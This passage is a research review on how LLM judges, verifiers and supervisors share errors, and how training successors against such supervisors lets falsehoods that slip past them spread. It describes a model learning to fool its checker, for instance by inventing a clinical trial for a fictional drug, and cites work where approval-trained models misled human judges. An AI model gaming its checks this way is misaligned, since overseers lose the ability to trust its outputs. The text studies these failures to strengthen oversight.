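Language models that judge written answers favour models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from other models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

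### Panels of judges

A developer may hope to cancel out one judge's errors by taking a majority vote among several. Studies of such panels usually report the ordinary correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail on the same items. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

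Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between pairs. If *ρ* is 0.4, even an unlimited number of judges is worth only 2.5 independent votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. Each judge was wrong on about 32% of items, so roughly a sixth of a typical judge's errors were shared by all nine.

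The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge and far below the 94% that Kohli's simulation predicted for independent judges. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Shared difficulty explained between 7% and 14% of the shortfall, depending on how finely Kohli measured it, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11%. The task is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings.

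A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. The configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel did better than every individual judge.

More capable judges may be less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three were worth 1.4 independent votes. Across a larger set of frontier judges, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40), so using judges from different companies added little independence.

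Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for the difficulty of each question, which barely changed the correlation on their main test. But they measured difficulty by how weaker judges performed, and those judges mostly failed on different questions, so the adjustment could have missed questions that are hard specifically for frontier models.

Other kinds of question give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

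In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had models estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Averaging the answers of 30 copies of one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected if the copies' errors had been randomly too high or too low on each question. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the disagreement within a team but left the shared error almost unchanged. The models were fairly small and open-weight (anyone can download their parameters), and larger ones may debate better.

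Shared error looks even worse in forecasting, but the figure partly reflects how error was defined. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old, on 568 questions about whether an event would happen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro defined error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so the outcome itself pushes all three errors in the same direction. Three forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance, with a little independent noise, would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. Better evidence of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

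### Repeated checks

A developer can run checks in sequence instead of taking a vote, and accept an answer only if it passes them all. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) worked out how such a cascade behaves when the checks share weaknesses.

Let *α* be the probability that a check wrongly accepts a particular false answer. The share of false answers that survive *k* checks is the average of *α*ᵏ over all of them. If *α* is 0.3 for every false answer, 30% survive one check and 9% survive two. If *α* is 1 for three in ten false answers and 0 for the rest, the same 30% survive every check. Real verifiers probably fall between these two cases. Each check removes the errors that are easy to catch, so a growing proportion of the remaining errors are hard to catch.

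Han calculated an intermediate case in which half the answers are false at the start, the average *α* is 0.3, and two verdicts on the same false answer have a correlation of 0.3.

| Number of checks | False share of accepted answers, independent checks | False share of accepted answers, correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
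| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

A developer who tested one check and assumed that the others were independent would underestimate the false share twentyfold after five checks.

In this case the false share keeps falling, though slowly. If some false answers always pass, there is a ceiling. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct at the start and *h* the share of false answers that no check ever catches. The accuracy of accepted answers then cannot exceed

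*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.05, the limit is about 99.4%, however many checks the developer adds.

This assumes that checks never reject a correct answer. When they do, a long cascade can reduce accuracy. In one of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of false ones on average, yet the accuracy of accepted answers eventually falls towards zero. This happens because false answers that almost always pass are more common than correct answers that almost always pass. These results all come from theory and simulated data. A developer could estimate the correlation for a real verifier by collecting two verdicts on each answer in a set known to be false.

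Correlated errors are a particular problem when a model checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then check answers with no indication of which model had written them. The odds of a checker accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

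Even when the model solved the problem afresh with the answer hidden, it repeated the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. Jin and colleagues also fed the verdicts back to the model over five rounds of revision, but it corrected only 1.5–5.9% of its initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. A second copy of a supervisor is therefore a poor check on the first, at least for questions like these.

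### Errors that only look shared

Kim and colleagues' 33% baseline does not account for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Suppose 80% of the models that get a question wrong choose one option and 10% choose each of the other two. Two models that chose independently in these proportions would agree 66% of the time, more than the 60% on Helm.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for how tempting each wrong answer was. For each pair among 38 models, they estimated this from the other 36, then measured how much more often the pair failed together than the estimate predicted. Some excess remained even among pairs with very different writing, so tempting answers don't fully explain the shared failures. The correction may also remove too much. If nearly all models wrongly believe that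 veltorin is safe with grapefruit juice, the method treats "safe" as a tempting answer and counts little of their agreement as excess.

A falsehood that both supervisor and successor tend to accept will get past the supervisor's checks, whatever the reason they accept it. The reason matters when choosing a remedy, because replacing one model with another achieves little if the question itself misleads both.

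If an answer key is wrong, an "error" that models share may be the correct answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys. The other questions were hard, depended on an image or referred to other questions that the models could not see. Manrique and colleagues found that some of their hardest legal questions relied on a missing document or a very recent ruling, and that one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

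Wrong answer keys don't seem to explain most of the correlation between models' errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having a wrong key, and removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

The way researchers run a test can also create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as would happen if the questions needed the same missing knowledge. Within a single model, such groups appeared only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one very small Llama model. These results show that a developer should shuffle the answer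 options before concluding that two models share a belief. They concern links between different questions, so they don't explain why two models give the same wrong answer to one question.

### Different models and different methods

An obvious remedy for correlated errors is to choose checkers that fail on different things. The frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested shared many errors with each other but very few with weaker open-weight judges (a correlation of 0.07). Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, and adding five open-weight judges raised this to 3.8.

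More independent votes did not always produce better verdicts. On the main test, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, presumably because the weaker judges added their own errors. On a second test, where the frontier judges were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A developer might get more from weaker judges by looking closer when they disagree than by giving them an equal vote.

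Average correlation can also be a misleading measure of a panel's reliability. In a controlled experiment, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels so that errors were concentrated where judges with a strong bias towards one answer position voted together. The correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable. In the unaltered data, removing one cluster of similar judges corrected 104 of the 319 wrong majority decisions on the main test.

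Checking across model families generally works better than checking within one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that a verifier improved another family's answers more than its own family's, and its own answers least. Stronger models wrongly accepted more errors from their own family but slightly fewer from other families. These results seem more hopeful than those for frontier judges, but the models were older and open-weight, and many of the problems had definite solutions, which are easier to check.

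Knowing which companies made two models is only a rough guide to how independent the models are. Tieman and Markou looked for a better guide by running pairs of models' answers to open-ended prompts through a file compressor. Texts with shared patterns compress better together than separately. After correcting for character frequency, they found that pairs whose answers had less in common shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks. The excess of shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The overall relationship is modest, but a developer could use this method to shortlist checkers without knowing any correct answers.

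Changing the method of checking may help even if the model stays the same. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, broke each solution into small steps and had models check whether a citation, a calculation or the problem itself justified every change from one step to the next. They compared this with two other methods, each of which used a different model to give the whole solution a confidence score. Each method approved answers to 105 of 185 expert-level problems, with similar accuracy but different mistakes. At least one method approved a wrong answer on 15 problems, but all three did so on only two, both of which have disputed answer keys.

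These numbers are small, and the two whole-solution judges overlapped no more with each other than one of them did with the step-by-step method. A second experiment isolates the effect of the method better because the same model, GPT-5.5, did both kinds of checking on 95 proofs with planted errors. It caught 29 of 32 hidden assumptions when it checked step by step and 20 when it judged the whole proof. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors.

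Jin and colleagues also got better results from the same models by asking a narrower question. When a model's second answer differed from its first, they turned the difference into a specific question about the image and gave it to a fresh copy without showing it either answer. In an initial test, this exposed 24% of the wrong answers the models had accepted, though it also overturned 12% of the right ones. For veltorin, a developer could ask which enzyme breaks down the drug and whether grapefruit juice blocks that enzyme, without mentioning safety. A model that has learned the false claim may still answer both questions correctly. If its training also taught it the wrong enzyme, these questions will not expose the mistake.

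## How training to satisfy a supervisor selects for falsehoods it misses

A supervisor misses some falsehoods because it happens to share the successor's mistakes, and training can add more. When a successor learns from a supervisor's scores, each accepted answer makes similar answers more likely, and a false answer that the supervisor fails to recognise scores as high as a true one. Training therefore removes the falsehoods the supervisor catches but keeps or multiplies those it misses. The strength of this effect depends on *optimization pressure*, which is how strongly training pushes a model towards whatever its supervisor scores highly.

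### A checker under pressure

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are true. A checker accepts 95% of the true answers and 10% of the false ones. The developer then trains the model on the checker's verdicts, and the model learns to write false answers that the checker accepts 60% of the time. For example, it might cite an invented clinical trial to support the false claim that the drug veltorin is safe with grapefruit juice.

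| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 665 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| False answers accepted | 30 of 300 | 180 of 300 |
| Acceptance rate | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| False share of accepted answers | 4.3% | 21.3% |

The acceptance rate has risen by 15 points, although the model is right just as often as before and the accepted answers are five times as likely to be false. The developer cannot distinguish this result from real progress by the acceptance rate alone. A model that was right 87.6% of the time would also have an acceptance rate of 84.5% if the checker still accepted only 10% of false answers.

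Correcting a false answer raises the chance that the checker accepts it from 10% to 95%, and disguising it perfectly raises the chance to 100%. Because these rates are so close, what the model learns depends mostly on which change is easier to find. Correcting the answer is probably easier if the model can work out the right one, but when the question is too hard for it, as the conclusion of a long research report might be, it may only be able to find a convincing falsehood.

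Undetected falsehoods can also spread when the model learns no new ways to get them past the checker. Suppose the checker always accepts the same 30 false answers and always rejects the other 270. A successor that learns to reproduce the accepted answers is wrong only 4.3% of the time, compared with 30% for its predecessor, but the checker misses all of its remaining errors. If the checker keeps rejecting a random 5% of true answers, the false share compounds slowly, rising to 4.5% in the next generation and 7% after ten.

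Optimization pressure can produce both mistakes and lies. If a model has wrongly learned that the drug veltorin is safe, it keeps the mistake because nothing in training contradicts it. If a model has learned that the drug is dangerous but invents a trial showing it is safe, training has taught it to lie, and more knowledge of pharmacology would only help it invent a more convincing trial.

### Over-optimization

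Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used reward models, which are networks that rate answers, and treated the scores from one large reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimised a language model to score highly with the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model peaked and then fell.

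When they optimised by choosing the best of many sampled answers, the curve followed a simple formula:

change in true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original, and is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β describes how quickly the smaller model's flaws erode the improvement. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, these distances are 2 and 4. Larger reward models and more preference data made the decline less severe.

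This experiment used a model's opinion of answer quality as the "truth", so the curve does not measure false statements directly. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues came closer to doing so by training models to win approval and having people with limited time judge the answers. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. This is essentially what happens in the table above, with people as the checker.

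Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that using several reward models together reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it, because the models made similar errors.

### A model that sets and marks its own questions

Optimization pressure is easiest to study in systems where the same family of models writes the questions, supplies the answers and learns from them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of one language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Each round has three steps:

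1. The Challenger trains to write questions that divide the Solver. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If a share *p* of the answers match it, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, minus a penalty for writing near-duplicates. The reward is highest when half the answers match.
2. The Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver again answers each one ten times. A filter keeps the questions on which three to seven answers match the most common one.
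3. The Solver trains on the questions that remain. It earns 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

The next round starts from the updated models. No step uses a correct answer from outside. If the Solver answers "24" five times, "18" three times and something else twice, training rewards "24" even if the right answer is 18.

The design also steers the loop towards questions that the loop marks badly. The Challenger gets the most reward when the Solver's answers are divided, which is when a vote is least reliable. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of VisPlay, a similar system that asks questions about images, in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*. The filter in R-Zero discards the easiest questions, on which the vote is most reliable. It also discards questions with almost no agreement, many of which are ambiguous or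 badly posed. Removing the filter lowered the trained model's scores.

Training a model on its own majority answers can still make it more accurate, because the training strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. Suppose a model answers 60 questions correctly 70% of the time. On another 40, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 70%. Its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give its favoured answer, accuracy rises to 60%. But before training, it would almost certainly have found the right answer to any given question within 16 attempts, and after training it gets those 40 questions wrong on every attempt.

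In R-Zero, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. But the pseudo-labels got worse from the beginning. Huang and colleagues checked them against GPT-4o's answers on 200 questions per round, and separately against answers from Google's Gemini.

*AERO* (Gao, Ma et al., 2026) reports a similar decline over five rounds, using DeepSeek-R1's answers as the reference. It also tests a different way of choosing labels. The model takes its two most common answers to a question, then solves the question again twice, assuming each time that a different one of them is wrong. The model keeps a label only if both new attempts reach the same answer.

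| Round | R-Zero, checked by GPT-4o | R-Zero, checked by Gemini | AERO, majority vote | AERO, re-solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 70% | 72% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 62% | 75% |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 45% | 65% |
| 4 | – | 42% | 43% | 61% |
| 5 | – | – | 35% | 51% |

By the fifth round of AERO, about two-thirds of the majority-vote labels were wrong, so a model trained on them would lose reward for most of the correct answers it gave. Heakl and colleagues report that the accuracy of VisPlay's labels fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

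The exact percentages are uncertain because the reference models also make mistakes, probably more of them on harder questions. GPT-4o's and Gemini's estimates of the accuracy of R-Zero's third-round labels differ by 14 points. Heakl and colleagues had people, rather than models, check 500 questions generated during this kind of training, and found that 24% of majority-vote labels and 18% of labels chosen by a model acting as judge were wrong.

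### Whether the questions simply got harder

The Challenger was writing harder questions, so falling label accuracy does not show that the Solver was getting worse. The GPT-4o comparison can separate the effect of harder questions from any decline in the Solver, because Huang and colleagues tested the Solver from every round on the questions from every round.

| Questions from | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 2 | Solver after round 3 | Pseudo-labels |
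|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 59.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% | 79% |
| Round 2 | 53.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% | 69% |
| Round 3 | 47.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% | 63% |

The first-round Solver scores 12 points lower on the third set of questions than on the first. The last Solver does slightly better than the first-round Solver on every set, though with 200 questions such small differences could be chance. Harder questions therefore seem to explain most of the 16-point fall in label accuracy. Gao and colleagues give the same explanation for the decline in AERO.

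*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) builds on R-Zero's code but uses a small amount of human data to guide the training loop. Its solver's reward dropped sharply each time the challenger supplied a new set of questions.

A fixed set of questions gives a cleaner test. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, trained models on 2,000 easy mathematics problems with correct answers, then had them label 18,000 harder ones. Their method, EasyRL, keeps the labels on which the model is most consistent, trains the model on them and returns to the remaining problems in the next round. Over three rounds of training on partly wrong labels, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's labels on the whole pool rose from 41% to 46%.

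EasyRL's labels improved on average, but the newly added ones got worse. In the second round, 29% of the 4,289 labels it selected from the leftover problems were correct, compared with 14% of the 1,055 it selected in the third. By then, the model could not solve most of the remaining problems, and even an answer it gave consistently was often wrong. The correct answers to the easy problems also stayed in the training data throughout, so the overall improvement is not self-correction in the strict sense.

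So harder questions explain much of the decline, but the decline is still harmful, because a false label trains the successor in the same way whether the supervisor has deteriorated or the question was always too hard for it. In R-Zero, training also made the questions harder, because it rewarded the Challenger for finding questions that the Solver answered inconsistently.

Majority voting causes a further problem even when the questions stay the same. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by majority vote on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 32.4% to 16.7%. The two final figures are equal, so the model solved five of the problems every time and never solved the other 25.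 The training that raised its accuracy also removed the occasional right answers that might have corrected its other mistakes.

They then measured those occasional right answers directly in a model trained on 500 other problems. Among the problems the majority got wrong, the share with at least one correct minority answer fell from 45.1% early in training to 38.3% later. Under the researchers' own method, EVOL-RL, that share rose from 45.3% to 55.5%, with similar accuracy on those problems. This is evidence against another explanation for the fall, that problems with correct minority answers are the easiest to fix and fixing them leaves a harder remainder.

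EVOL-RL still rewards the majority answer most, but it adds reward for unusual reasoning within both the majority and minority answers and discourages the model from becoming too certain. On the 30 competition problems, the trained model reached 20.6% accuracy and solved 40.9% at least once in 16 attempts. This is encouraging for self-correction because the training didn't require known correct answers. But the method can't identify which minority answers are correct, so it leaves correction possible but doesn't make it likely.

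It is less clear how far false labels caused the later fall in R-Zero's benchmark scores. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after a round in which Gemini judged 71% of its labels correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with labels that were 49% correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that label errors are probably not the main cause and suggest a loss of diversity or amplification of the model's own biases, which would fit the results of Zhou and colleagues. When a single model both wrote and answered the questions, its labels were worse in every round and its scores declined after the first round, perhaps because it was overconfident about questions it had written.

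The benchmark gains are also weak evidence that the labels taught the models anything true. Most of these self-training experiments used Qwen models, and Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that even random rewards could raise some Qwen models' mathematics scores, apparently by drawing out abilities the models already had.

Performance does not always decline within a few rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a system that trains models on images without outside data, and its average accuracy was still rising after five rounds, at 56.6%. With EasyRL, a smaller model's average score fell from 40.4 to 39.5 in the fifth round, but two questions on one small test caused the whole drop.

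### A habit that spread to later models

The self-training loops above ran for a few rounds in a laboratory, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a habit that spread across several released models. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

The company traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward for playful language. It had not intended to reward mentions of goblins, but in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problems without them.

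The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But as mentions increased under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI then found many examples containing the two words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a feedback loop in which a reward makes a habit more common, the model's answers become training data, and training on them strengthens the habit. The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality.

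The goblin case shows that an accidental preference in a reward can spread beyond the setting in which it applied and reach the data for a later model before anyone finds the cause. It does not show a falsehood compounding, because a habit of mentioning goblins is a matter of style. OpenAI also does not say how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the fine-tuning data and how much from the reward. Users noticed the odd word and engineers could search for it, but a reward that slightly favoured reassuring medical answers would not produce such a conspicuous word.

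### Ways to limit the selection

A developer can reduce optimization pressure by stopping early or by penalising the model for moving far from its starting point. In R-Zero, the smallest model did best after one round and the 4-billion-parameter model after three, so stopping at those points would have kept the gains. But the researchers found those peaks using benchmarks with known answers. In the 1,000-answer example, the acceptance rate keeps rising while the accepted answers get worse, so it doesn't show a developer when to stop.

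Limiting how far each generation moves may also fail to limit how far the lineage moves from the original model. On the invented curve, the true score peaks at a distance of 2 and loses its whole gain at 4. If each successor starts from its predecessor's parameters and moves a distance of 1 in the same direction, the second generation is the best and the fourth is no better than the original. Starting every generation from the original model would avoid this accumulation, as it mostly did for the traits that Roe and colleagues studied.

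Another approach is to test the model with a fresh supervisor, one whose verdicts played no part in its training, because falsehoods that fool one supervisor may not fool another. In the example, the trained model had 665 true and 180 false answers accepted. If a fresh supervisor again accepts 95% of the true answers and 10% of the false ones, 2.8% of the answers it accepts are false. If it instead accepts half of the 180 falsehoods every time, as the first supervisor did, and 10% of the other half, the figure is 13.5%. The previous findings on correlated errors make the second case a serious possibility when both supervisors are frontier models. The test also stops being independent once the fresh supervisor's verdicts are used in training. A developer who keeps retraining until the model passes is also selecting for falsehoods that supervisor misses, though more slowly.

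Supervisors might catch these falsehoods if they improve along with the models they train, but their ability to check answers would have to grow at least as fast as the difficulty of checking them. In R-Zero, it grew more slowly. The first-round Solver's accuracy dropped by 12 points on the third set of questions, and two more rounds of training recovered only 3.5 of those points.

Training models directly for the supervisor's role may help. AERO trains its model to criticise answers as well as write them, and *J-Zero* (2026) develops a judge alongside the challenger and the solver. By the fifth round, AERO's re-solving method was 16 points more accurate than majority voting, but its accuracy had still fallen to 51%. A critic that learns from its lineage's own verdicts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

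Heakl and colleagues had more success by giving the supervisor an easier task. Their model converts an image into a structured record, such as a list of objects with their colours and positions. Fixed programs write questions from the record and compute the answers, and the model checks only the individual facts each answer depends on, such as whether a particular mug is blue. Human raters judged 94% of the resulting answers correct, compared with 76% for majority voting. For the smallest model tested, the average gain on ten benchmarks grew from 3.18 points to 3.84 over three rounds.

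The programs are never trained, so the model cannot learn to make them accept a wrong count. But the same model fills in the record and checks the facts, so it can still misread an image and then confirm its misreading.

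## Checks from outside the lineage

A developer needs *external verification* to catch a misreading that the model confirms. This is a check whose result does not depend on the beliefs of any model in the lineage.

Even a weak outside check can limit how many errors a lineage accumulates. In the earlier example with visible and hidden errors, nothing ever removed a hidden error, so the total would eventually have climbed towards 100%. If an outside check exposes one hidden error in ten in each generation and the developer corrects those errors, the total settles at about 7.4%. If the check exposes half, the total settles at about 3.8%. Both figures assume that the check can reach every kind of hidden error, which real checks cannot.

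### Degrees of independence

The table lists some common checks, roughly from the most independent to the least.

| Check | What decides the verdict | How a false claim can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Fixed rules of logic | The formal statement differs from the intended claim, or the checker has a bug |
| Running code | What the program does when tested | The tests leave out the case that fails |
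| Measurement | The physical world | The instrument is biased or the sample is too small |
| Human expert | The expert's knowledge and judgement | The expert shares the mistake or has too little time |
| Archive of human text | What people wrote before the lineage began | The writers were wrong, or nobody wrote about the question |
| Another company's model | That model's training | Both models learned the same mistake |

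Parts of this order are debatable. An archive that predates the first model cannot contain the lineage's mistakes, while a pharmacologist may have learned about veltorin from a chatbot. But the pharmacologist can answer questions that nobody had asked when the archive was written. Another company's model belongs at the bottom because frontier judges from different companies share many errors, as Hossain and colleagues found.

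A check also becomes less independent if the lineage supplies part of it. When a model writes both a program and its tests, the result still comes from running the code, but the model has chosen what to test.

A check can be independent of the models and still be inaccurate. A blood analyser that always reads too low would make veltorin with grapefruit juice look safer than it is, even if no model had influenced its readings. Models trained on those readings could learn the analyser's errors in place of their own.

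### Retraining on verified answers

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out when this happens in linear regression. In each round, a model generates answers, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains only on the accepted answers. The verifier has its own estimate, θ_c, of the true weights θ*. It accepts an answer *y* to a question with features *x* if

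|*y* − *x*·θ_c| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + σ_c

The left side is the distance between the model's answer and the one the verifier would have given. On the right, ‖*x*‖ is the length of the feature vector and σ_c is an allowance for noise. The verifier's *bias* is the distance between θ_c and θ*. Its *selectivity* depends on *r*, since it accepts fewer answers when *r* is smaller. The verifier replies only yes or no and never reveals its estimate.

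Filtering discards answers far from the verifier's estimate, which reduces the random error that the model picked up from its limited original data. But it also pulls the model towards the verifier's bias. Let *v* be the model's initial random error (as an average square) along one direction. With plenty of accepted answers, and leaving out a small cross term, one round changes the squared error from *v* to

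*m*²*v* + *b*²

where *m* is below 1 and *b* is the pull from the verifier's bias. If *m* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.04, filtering helps as long as *b* is below about 0.17. If ten times as much original data had reduced *v* to 0.004, *b* would have to be below about 0.055. A better model therefore needs a more accurate verifier.

After *k* rounds, the expected squared distance between the model's weights and the verifier's estimate is at most ρ²ᵏ times its initial value, plus a sampling error, where ρ is below 1. If the number of accepted answers keeps growing from round to round, the sampling error also vanishes and the weights converge to the verifier's estimate. Selectivity affects how fast they converge, but not the value they converge to.

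For example, suppose veltorin's half-life, the time in which its level in the blood falls by half, is really 10 hours. The first model's answers average 12 hours, with a standard deviation of 1 hour. The verifier believes that the half-life is 9 hours. Each new model learns the average of the accepted answers and varies its own answers by the same amount. With unlimited answers, the averages are:

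| Round | Verifier accepts 7–11 hours | Error | Verifier accepts 8–10 hours | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Limit | 9.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

With the more lenient verifier, the model is almost exactly right after two rounds, and every later round makes it worse. The developer would see no sign of this in the acceptance rate, which rises from 16% at the start to 70%, 84% and eventually 95%. With the stricter verifier, the model reaches the wrong answer sooner.

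The verifier still halves the original error in the end. Without it, the average would have stayed at 12 hours. But with the same verifier, a model that started at 10.5 hours would finish with twice its original error. An outside check therefore helps in the long run only if it is closer to the truth than the lineage already is.

### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real digits and had it produce new ones. A second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, served as the verifier and kept the most realistic-looking 10% of images of each digit.

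They scored the generators by Fréchet inception distance, a statistical measure of how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better). After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without a verifier, the images deteriorated badly.

The strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 real digits, so its verdicts passed on information that the first generator had never seen. This is correction from outside the lineage by the definition used here. Verifiers trained on fewer real digits produced smaller gains, and weak ones led to an early plateau or a decline. When the first generator had also trained on all 60,000 digits, filtering no longer improved it but still prevented collapse. This fits the formula, since filtering can't improve a generator much when it makes few random errors.

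The same kind of generator was also scored on the negative evidence lower bound, which estimates how poorly a generator accounts for real test images, so lower is again better. The score improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds, then worsened, ending at about 111 after 50 rounds, compared with 92.12 for training on all the real digits. The images kept getting sharper even as the score worsened. Yi and colleagues attribute this to a verifier that favors realistic images and tends to reject digits that are hard to generate. Adding more generated images per round sped up the early gains but led to about the same final score.

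In a language experiment, SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, summarised news articles. The verifier kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written summaries of the same articles. Over 15 rounds of training on the filtered summaries, scores rose and then levelled off, while unfiltered training brought no clear gain. But shared words are a crude test of truth, because "veltorin is safe with grapefruit juice" contains almost every word of "veltorin is not safe with grapefruit juice".

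### When a perfect verifier leaves errors in place

Even an unbiased verifier leaves some problems unsolved. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) analysed a verifier that has the true answer and accepts only answers within a distance δ of it. The model adds random variation of size *s* to its answers, as a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

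If this variation is small compared with the model's errors, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions that the model already gets nearly right, and training on them changes it little. Suppose a supervisor calls the veltorin mixture safe in all forty wordings. A perfect verifier rejects all forty answers, so the successor's training data contains nothing about the mixture, and a successor that already believed the claim would keep believing it. If the supervisor gave the warning even occasionally, the verifier would accept those answers. Some randomness helps, although too much adds noise to the accepted answers or leaves too few of them.

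Over several generations, the result depends on the ratio of δ to *s*. When the ratio is small enough and the verifier accepts enough answers, the part of the squared error that comes from the first model shrinks in each generation to at most

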